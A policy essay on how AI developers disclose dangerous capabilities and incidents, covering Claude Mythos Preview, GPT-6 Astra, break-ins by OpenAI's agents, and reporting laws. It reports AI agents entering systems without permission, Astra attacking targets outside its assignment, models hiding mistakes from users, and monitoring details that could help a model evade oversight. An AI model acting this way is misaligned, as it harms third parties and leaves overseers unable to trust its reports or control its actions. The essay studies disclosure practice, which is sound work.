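Private warning is harder in practice because a developer may not know who runs the vulnerable systems and may favour its own customers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, interviewed 66 experts and then proposed a remedy in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). Dual-use capabilities can be used for serious harm or for defence.

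Under the proposal, anyone who finds a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator, preferably within the US government. The finder might be the developer, a company it hired to test the model, an independent researcher or a government tester. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to defenders, who might include government agencies, other AI companies, or firms that make DNA to order. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public hears about the capability.

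In the proposal's hypothetical case, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. CISA confirms the result while the company strengthens its security against theft. The government and the company then use the model to find flaws so that others can repair them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

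In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it shared the model with about 50 defenders (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026), which it selected itself. A public body would have a better claim to decide whether a hospital network or a bank should get help first, and it would have no product to sell to either.

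Companies have reasons not to report to a coordinator. They fear that officials will leak trade secrets, and confirming that a model has an illegal capability can itself be a crime. If the law doesn't clearly define dual-use capabilities, cautious companies will flood the coordinator with trivial reports while others report nothing. The institute therefore recommends legal protection for those who report and a common vocabulary for judging how serious a capability is.

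The proposal includes less about what a government might do with the information. Some government agencies break into foreign networks as part of their work, and they may prefer that certain flaws stay unfixed. The proposal also covers only American companies, law and government, so a hospital in Brazil would depend on American officials to warn it. A coordinator would be more trustworthy if it had to pass on every serious report within a fixed time and had no role in espionage.

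When the institute wrote, an order by President Biden required developers to report some test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation still evaluates some companies' models, and its founders intended it as a clearinghouse where laboratories would voluntarily submit models. The center could do some of a coordinator's work, but only for companies that choose to take part.

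### Models that a company uses internally

The public has even less chance of discovering a capability if the company only uses the model internally. Developers increasingly use their best models to write code, run experiments and help train later models. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models they use internally. Their proposal also covers models that are on sale, because a model that helps build its successor poses the same internal risks whether or not customers can use it.

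They list more than a dozen questions, and would give priority to four because the answers are valuable and relatively safe to disclose:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond?
- Broadly, how do the internal model's capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What proportion of the changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

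Answering the second question requires the first level of detail and some of the second. An answer might be that the internal model is much better at breaking into networks than any model on sale. This would alert governments that similar models may soon reach customers, without giving attackers any instructions.

Some of the other answers could help a rival or an attacker. For example, if a company revealed that it had moved most of its computing power from serving customers to internal research, competitors might hurry to do the same. Details of a monitoring system could help a thief or the model itself evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a public summary, with fuller accounts for regulators and trusted testers. They see less danger in describing how a company trains a model to behave well, since this usually reveals no specific weakness.

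They want a new report after any significant change, and at least every 90 days. A developer could put the information in its system cards instead, but those come out with releases, and internal use continues between them. The company would still have to decide what counts as a significant change, and it may be slow to recognize one that would embarrass it.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders could not verify much of a written report, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because regulators can use the written record against them later. This seems too optimistic, because a record exposes a false statement only if somebody eventually gets other evidence. Outside testing is more reassuring. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, which no report by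 Anthropic alone would have contained. METR has since examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single assessment.

### Four warnings compared

In four well-known cases, developers or researchers announced a dangerous capability and held something back.

| Case | What they said | What they withheld | What others could check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | The model could mass-produce plausible text, such as fake news | The larger versions, which OpenAI released in stages over nine months | Almost everything, since others copied the model and OpenAI then released it in full |
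| Toxic molecules (Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, 2022) | A drug-discovery model had suggested 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours | The new molecules' structures | That some known nerve agents were among the results, but not whether the new molecules were as toxic as predicted |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | The model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser | General access, and details of unrepaired flaws | Its performance in government tests, and flaws that developers had since repaired |
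| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August and September 2026) | The model might have reached, and then had reached, the company's Critical level for cyber attacks | The full cyber capability, except from a small group of testers | Its behaviour in government simulations |

OpenAI called its delayed release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this is weak evidence of futility, because many wrongdoers have less skill and computing power than the most capable imitators. One of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, told them that delays in disclosing software flaws often last about a month, whereas OpenAI's lasted several. But OpenAI was not waiting for a patch, so the comparison with software gave no guidance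 on how long to wait.

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show the warning was wrong. The delay may have helped, the model may have been less useful to propagandists than OpenAI feared, or misuse may have escaped notice.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina and colleagues, warned other chemists that drug-discovery models could be used to design toxic molecules. Their model normally penalised toxicity, and they changed it to reward toxicity instead. Publishing this idea revealed part of the method, but many specialists could have thought of it themselves, and those who hadn't couldn't guard against it. A list of the molecules the model generated would have added little to the warning and might have given a poisoner a place to start.

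### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to a group of partner companies and more than 40 other organisations to use for defence. It also released a 244-page system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the company's first system card for a model it was not selling generally.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, disclosed a lot about the model's strength. In one experiment, they gave models known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. They explain in a footnote that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps malicious code away from the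 rest of the computer. The result is therefore good evidence that the model had improved, but not that its exploits could take over an ordinary user's computer.

They also described their method for finding flaws, including the wording of the basic request. This gave attackers little help, because the team had used the same simple set-up with earlier models and attackers could not use Mythos Preview. Defenders could use the method with models already on sale. The walkthroughs of finished exploits are harder to justify. Programmers had already fixed the flaws involved, but the team warns in the same post that many people install fixes late and that models can now quickly turn a published fix into an attack.

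Anthropic withheld details of more than 99% of the flaws it had found because nobody had fixed them yet. It published hashes of the relevant documents so that readers could check some of its claims later. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, and nobody can later substitute a different file with the same hash. If Anthropic publishes a file that matches, readers will know that it had the file in April.

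Publishing hashes of withheld documents is a clever way to keep information back without asking for complete trust. Its weakness, as Carlini and colleagues point out, is that the file behind a hash could be empty. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so readers can at least tell if it breaks that promise. But the hashes cover only about a dozen flaws and exploits, whereas Anthropic claimed to have found thousands.

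The UK's AI Security Institute soon tested the model independently. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. The institute also had it try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed in a second simulation, this one of industrial equipment, though Anthropic reported in May that the institute had since seen it complete both.

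Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but the institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

In April, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. By 22 May, outside firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 of those (69%) high or critical. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but the model seems to have exaggerated severity more often than the first sample suggested. Anthropic published the new numbers without pointing this out.

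The same update shows why dangerous software capabilities may be harder to defend against than the ease of patching suggests. Each flaw may be easy to patch, but the model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and knew of repairs for only 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure leaves out the slowest repairs if it covers only finished ones. In the worked example, this means that repair can be slow when there are a thousand flaws, even if any one of them could be fixed quickly. Anthropic later said that it would shift its support towards disclosing flaws, fixing them and getting the repairs to users.

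On 10 June, about two months after the warning, *Anthropic Debuts New "Safe" Mythos AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released a Mythos model to the public with restrictions.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks, according to Reuters. The April 2025 edition of the company's Preparedness Framework reserved that level for models with abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model was its first at the Critical level for cyber attacks.

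"Cannot rule out" honestly describes incomplete tests, and it gave defenders more than three weeks' notice. But the phrase is also almost impossible to prove wrong, so a company can get the attention a warning brings without committing to a claim. A company that uses it should therefore say which results worry it, which tests remain, and when it expects to decide.

Two days after the confirmation, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests about cyber attacks. The AI Security Institute's results followed on 28 September. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the institute had tested an earlier version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters off. In 29.2% of the simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by corrupting software they relied on. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6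 Sol did so in 6.3%.

This finding concerns what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, and a capability level doesn't describe tendencies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggested in 2024 that developers also report worrying tendencies. The tendency may matter more than the level to a customer who plans to let Astra work unsupervised.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

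When a company calls its own product dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. The day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played". He objected that the tests were run with sandboxing switched off, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* quotes harsher criticism, including "BS from self-delusion" from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It also notes that the announcement followed several weeks of bad publicity for Anthropic.

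Financial Express' *Claude Mythos overhyped?* summarises more specific objections from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group. She said that Anthropic had not compared the model independently with others, that outsiders could not evaluate it, and that it was unclear how much people had helped it. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release.

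Other critics think the companies want to influence regulation. The ABC News story links Anthropic's and OpenAI's September 2026 warnings to their plans to sell shares and their wish to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracts from harms that already exist, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. That shows consistency, but the company could have had the same commercial interest all along.

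A company can have a selfish motive for making a true claim, so we can't tell from its motives whether the capability is real. The AI Security Institute, a government body, got access to the model and compared it with others, which addresses part of Khlaaf's complaint. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own product.

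The two sides are also partly talking about different skills: finding flaws and exploiting them. Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that Schneier could not know this without the data whose absence he was criticising. But Carlini and colleagues themselves said that models already on sale were extremely good at finding flaws, even if Mythos Preview found more flaws, and more serious ones. They saw the larger jump in exploiting flaws, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives that jump as a main reason for the restricted release. Evidence that a cheaper model can find the same flaw therefore addresses only part of Anthropic's claim.

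Delays count against the charge that disclosure is advertising, because they cost money and an advertiser would want sales as well as attention. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had paused training of its most advanced models. But it is hard to say how much Anthropic sacrificed. It gave participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and set a price for use beyond that, so the programme may have won it large customers. Critics also suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone, in which case it could not have sold much more during those months.

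The strongest reason to tolerate self-interested warnings is that silence may be worse. A developer that expects to be mocked for reporting a danger can release the model without comment or use it privately, leaving defenders to find out when the attacks begin. False alarms also do harm, since people who have heard several are likely to ignore the next. How much harm they do depends on what the developer asks for. A company loses very little by installing updates faster in response to an exaggerated warning, but a law that only the largest developers can afford to obey may do lasting damage, so a legislature should demand better evidence before passing one.

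### Telling a warning from a sales pitch

The most useful evidence is a claim that could be proved false, such as "our model took over this network in three of ten attempts" rather than "our model is too dangerous to release." A company can make such a claim even about secrets, as Anthropic did with its hashes, if it sets a date for revealing them and keeps to it.

Readers should also check that the developer tested older and rival models with the same tools, time and human help as the new one, and said which defences were missing. If the new model had ten times as much computing power as the old one, for example, that may account for most of the improvement.

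Honest warnings usually include disappointing results, which someone trying to sell the model would have little reason to mention. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had failed to turn one flaw into a working exploit, and that another, which had gone unnoticed for 16 years, was not critical after all.

Independent testers add much more if they can choose their own tests and publish without the company's permission. Testers who partner with the company are less credible, because it gave them early access and they may hope for more. Results are also more useful before a release, when they can still change the developer's decision. The institute's findings about Astra appeared more than three weeks after the rollout began.

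Finally, a reader can look at the developer's advice. In April, Carlini and colleagues told defenders to install patches faster and to search for flaws with models already on sale, including those from other companies. Anyone could follow this advice without paying Anthropic. The May update repeated the advice about patches, but it also promoted Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's business customers.

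## Setting a deadline for disclosure

A developer's promise to disclose incidents "promptly" is weak because nobody can tell exactly when the developer has broken it. A deadline of a set number of days is more useful, but only if it also specifies when the count starts, which often makes more difference than the number of days.

### What starts the clock

A disclosure deadline could run from the event itself, from the first suspicion of it, or from its confirmation. Suppose a developer's model breaks into a library's computer on 1 March, an automated alert flags the session on 20 April, and investigators confirm the break-in on 1 June. If the developer has ten days to tell the library, the deadline is 11 March, 30 April or 11 June, depending on the starting point. Changing the starting point can move the deadline by three months, while doubling the limit to 20 days would move it by only ten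 days.

The date of the event is the hardest for a company to manipulate. But a deadline that runs from that date can pass before anyone at the company knows about the event, as in this example, and then the company cannot comply. The date is more useful for judging the company's monitoring afterwards, because a long gap between an event and its discovery suggests that the monitoring is poor.

If the deadline runs from the first suspicion, victims are warned while they can still do the most about it. However, most suspicions come to nothing, and staff may avoid recording one if that starts the clock. A rule of this kind therefore needs a trigger that leaves a record, such as an employee or an automated system opening a case.

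Starting the deadline period at confirmation produces the fewest false alarms but gives the company more control over the timing, since it can postpone confirmation by running another check. The start date also depends on what the company has to confirm. Investigators may establish within a day that a model entered somebody's computer, but need months to work out why.

Some companies might prefer to start counting even later, when managers decide that a case is fit to publish. A company could then ignore a case for a year and still claim to have met a one-week deadline, as long as it published within a week of that decision.

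### The 90-day rule in software security

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws raises a similar problem, because a finder who waited for the vendor's permission to publish might wait forever. Security researchers therefore usually give the vendor a deadline, typically 90 days after the private report, and then publish whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

The deadline runs from the day the finder reports the flaw to the maker, a date both know. Counting from this date leaves out any time the finder waited before reporting, but this is usually a minor weakness because an independent researcher has little to gain from waiting.

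The best-known example is Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software made by Google and other companies. Under the rules it adopted in 2021, a software maker has 90 days to release a patch. If the maker meets the deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days instead of 90.

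Project Zero's figures from February 2022 suggest that 90 days is usually enough. Makers had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws (93%) that it reported under its deadline between 2019 and 2021. In 2021 they took 52 days on average, down from about 80 in 2018. The deadline may have sped them up. But most of the reports went to Microsoft, Apple and Google itself, which have large security teams, and a volunteer who maintains a small program might take much longer.

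In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws earlier. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the maker and the product and the date the 90 days end, but no technical details. This lets companies that build the affected software into their own products prepare for a patch. An AI developer could likewise set one date for announcing that a problem exists and a later one for explaining it.

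### OpenAI's policy for flaws in other people's software

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company's staff and AI systems find in software made by others. Like Project Zero, OpenAI first reports each flaw privately. A security engineer reviews every report before it goes out, even if an automated system found the flaw.

Under the policy, however, OpenAI does "not commit to strict publication timelines" and usually waits for the maker's explicit consent. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, if the maker is unreachable or hasn't acted diligently, or if the law requires publication. It may also do so when publication is essential to protect itself, its users, other people or the public interest. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy.

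There is a good argument for flexible deadlines, since AI systems can find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them. If a developer sent one small project 200 reports on the same day, the volunteers would probably not have repaired most of the flaws when the 90-day deadline expired, and publishing the rest would expose the project's users.

But a maker that ignores a report from OpenAI faces no disclosure deadline, and the exceptions are so broad that outsiders could hardly show that OpenAI had broken the policy. Anthropic has promised to publish its withheld documents about Mythos Preview's findings within 135 days of reporting each flaw, a promise that is much easier to check. A developer could also keep a fixed deadline and send a small project only as many reports as its volunteers can handle, starting with the most serious.

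### When a developer's own model has entered someone's system

The deadline rule for software flaws fits less well when a developer's own model has broken into another organisation. A software maker needs time to write a patch, and usually nobody has exploited the flaw yet. An organisation that has been broken into needs to start looking for damage immediately, and the developer that could warn it is also responsible for the break-in.

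The table gives the main dates for five cases from 2026.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Affected organisation heard from the developer | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unclear, but Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Australian prime minister on 24 September |
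| OpenAI and RubyGems, a library of software packages | May | Unclear | Unclear | Outside researchers in September |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Late July | Unclear | Anthropic on 30 July |
| Google and three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | Google in September, after a newspaper asked |

The delay before the public heard was similar for Anthropic and OpenAI when measured from the event, but very different when measured from discovery. The public heard about the earliest Anthropic breach three to four months after it happened, and about the Medicare breach after 98 days. The programmer Willison (2026) writes on his blog that OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own logs. Anthropic published its findings nine days after that announcement, whereas at least 43 days passed between OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach and the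 prime minister's disclosure.

A discovery date alone can make a company look prompt when it simply hadn't checked for problems, though. Anthropic had held the logs of its first breach since April but searched them only after a competitor's embarrassment. Readers need the dates of both the incident and its discovery to tell whether a company was slow to notice a problem or slow to admit it. Without a discovery date, they can't tell which was true of Google.

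OpenAI disclosed fastest when someone else had already made the incident public. It announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after connecting the attack to its agents, and five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. It published a full technical report on 26 August. The Medicare breach was much less serious and was found in a review of a huge volume of records, which may explain some of the difference in speed. But outsiders didn't know about the Medicare breach in August, so none of them were pressing the company about it.

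The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that fast disclosure is possible. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in its tests unsuccessfully targeted real people and organisations. The institute had published its report on the tests by 5 August, about a week later. On 23 October, Anthropic described what appears to be the most serious of these incidents, which involved fake identities.

### The wiki incident

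OpenAI set its own deadlines after outsiders exposed another case. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history.

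OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. But Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about it and chosen not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI replied that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company also said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and that it was "past time" to define one. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's goals, instructions or limits.

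This defence is partly right. Anyone could edit the wiki, so writing on it was not a break-in. OpenAI has signed a European code that counts reporting deadlines from when a company becomes aware of an incident, but The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of the code's categories. Even so, whoever ran the site had thousands of unwanted posts on it, whatever OpenAI called them. By calling them a research finding rather than a security incident, OpenAI decided that it had no deadline for disclosing them.

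OpenAI also complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it their findings before publication. The complaint is fair in principle, but according to Gizmodo, two anonymous sources had told Reuters that OpenAI learned of the incident weeks earlier. If the sources were right, OpenAI could have reviewed its own records without seeing the report.

### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. In one case, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. In others, models hid mistakes from users.

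Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible incident. Investigators then assess what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks:

- If a case needs little further investigation, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
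- If it is complex, there is no fixed timetable.

Gulf News gives the number of days but not the event that starts the count, which might be an employee flagging the case or investigators assigning it to a track. If an employee flags a case on a Monday and investigators take four weeks to put it on the fastest track, the six business days end on the Tuesday of the following week if counted from the flag, or four weeks after that if counted from the assignment. A company that counts from the assignment can therefore meet its target even when it publishes long after the case was flagged.

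We can't tell from the first six reports whether OpenAI keeps to the targets, because the incidents happened before it set them. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the uploaded citation dates from October 2025, 11 months before the report, and agents shared files over the public internet in April 2026. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it could combine several cases or include them in a system card. Waiting may be sensible for a research paper about a pattern, but not for a warning that somebody could act on.

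OpenAI deserves some credit for deciding to report behaviour it can't yet fully explain. It also warned that the six reports were not a complete account and didn't reflect the full severity of the incidents the framework covers.

### The framework and the Medicare breach

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, while researching medical spending. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the event and at least 29 days after discovering it.

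OpenAI's later targets of six and 12 business days would not have applied, even if they had been in force. Counted from 12 August, they would have ended on 20 and 28 August. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that cases affecting a third party instead go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish "an initial notice as soon as possible". The Hugging Face attack would have gone into the same category, according to CNA.

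OpenAI has therefore set fixed deadlines for the incidents in which delay matters least. It has a reason to publish the others more slowly, since describing a flaw in a government website could help attackers until the government repairs it. But that doesn't justify having no fixed deadline for privately warning the victim.

Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's post of 16 September didn't mention the Medicare breach, although the company had known about it since August. The omission is easier to defend than the late email. Services Australia had confirmed the flaw and taken the portal offline only the evening before, and was still working out what the agent had done. An announcement that day could have alerted other attackers to a weakness that the agency had barely begun to examine.

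The affected officials couldn't tell which deadline applied to them. On 18 September, an employee in the responsible minister's office read about the six- and 12-day targets and asked whether either applied to the breach. Garrett McDonald, who runs cybersecurity at Services Australia, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. His caution was understandable that week, but such an open-ended agreement would let a government hide an embarrassing breach from voters. Software security researchers use fixed deadlines largely to prevent the software's maker from having this kind of veto.

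The documents also show that an email may not alert a government promptly. OpenAI wrote to an address where the public can report security flaws, and the agency's staff first saw the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing the following Tuesday.

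OpenAI may have been following its habits from software security. It described a "security vulnerability" in its email, and under its outbound policy it generally sends such reports through the recipient's normal channel. That is a sensible way to report a bug, but after a break-in the developer should telephone the organisation and keep trying until somebody responsible confirms that they have understood.

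### What Australia and Singapore asked for

Albanese objected on 24 September to both the delay and the way OpenAI had notified his government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised to notify affected organisations immediately and then give regular updates.

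Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't told it. In such a case, a deadline that starts when the victim discovers the breach would never start.

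On 13 October, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, answered two days later that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, he did not commit to a timeline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

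Lehane's answer can be consistent with Kwon's, because a company can be confident that its model entered a network while knowing very little about what the model did there. But if "confident" means confident about everything that happened, OpenAI has returned to the practice Kwon apologised for. OpenAI should say what it must be confident of before it calls.

Lehane also argued that some countries prefer a deep analysis while others want to hear as soon as OpenAI knows. This is a weak reason for delay, since a developer can send a short notice on the first day and the analysis when it is ready. Governments that dislike partial information can ignore the notice, but weeks of delay can't be undone for those that wanted to know early.

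His call for common standards was more persuasive. If forty countries each set their own deadline and definition of an incident, staff would spend the first days after a breach reading rules. Lehane said OpenAI would support legislation. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which Kwon said the company would welcome.

OpenAI has since put considerable effort into looking for other incidents. Kwon said its review would go back to November 2025, and Information Age reports that it covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. By the October hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. That is good evidence that OpenAI is now warning people, but it doesn't show how quickly. OpenAI lets each organisation decide whether to be named, and otherwise publishes only a general account. It could publish how long its warnings took without identifying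 the organisations, for example by stating that it told half of them within two days of discovery and took three weeks at most.

Some organisations have also run their own investigations. In early October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said it had found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and heavy traffic. Willison notes that the edits seem to have begun on 12 May. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise to give immediate notice, because OpenAI may not have reached those records or may not have counted test edits as an incident. A published definition of an incident would help settle whether such edits count.

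### Separate deadlines for warning and publication

A developer whose model may have entered someone else's system could give itself 72 hours to warn the organisation. The clock would start when an employee or an automated system opened a case with specific evidence of entry, and stop only when a responsible person acknowledged the warning. The first message could be short: "We think our model entered your booking server on 3 May. We don't yet know what it copied. Please keep your logs and call this number."

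A second deadline would require the developer to publish within 90 days of that acknowledgement. The developer should publish earlier if the organisation has repaired the weakness or announced the breach. If repairs take longer, the developer could extend the deadline once, with a public notice that an incident had occurred and a new date for the details.

Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to warn Services Australia by about 15 August, and it missed that date by 26 days. Even if the agency had acknowledged a warning on 15 August, publication would not have been due until 13 November, and Albanese's announcement came well before then. The serious failure was the late private warning, and OpenAI's published targets don't cover private warnings.

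The main objection to a 72-hour limit is that it will produce false alarms. Even a very accurate detector will flag many harmless runs in a review of billions, and an organisation that has received several mistaken warnings may ignore the next one. The 72 hours should therefore start only when there is specific evidence, such as a record that the model read files it had no permission to read, rather than with every unusual line in a log.

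The same two deadlines could work for misuse by customers. Anthropic published the GTG-1002 espionage case about two months after detecting it, which would have met the 90-day limit. Dangerous capabilities need a different rule, because there may be no fix to wait for. A developer can still set a date for announcing that the capability exists, but not for publishing the method.

A developer could also avoid triggering either deadline by not searching its logs. A deadline based on discovery can't prevent this, but if every report also gave the date of the event, readers could at least see when a company regularly took four months to notice break-ins to its systems.

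## Which legal duties stand in for a disciplinary body

No authority can discipline AI developers the way a bar authority disciplines lawyers, but several laws serve part of the same purpose. Some require developers to report serious incidents to a government, and others punish false or misleading statements.

### The reporting laws

The table compares the laws of two American states and the European Union in early December 2026.

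| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
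| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
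| What becomes public | Safety frameworks, and a report on each new model | The same | Summaries of both, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

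The deadlines start at different moments. New York's 72 hours begin when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which cites the regulator. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by waiting to confirm the incident. California's deadline runs from the day the developer "discovers" the incident, a word the law doesn't define. The European code's deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

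The first report can be brief. New York asks for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California asks for the same four things and lets the developer amend the report later. Developers therefore have little reason to wait until an investigation is complete before reporting.

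The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies whether or not a developer signs the voluntary European code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the European Commission that it complies by other means.

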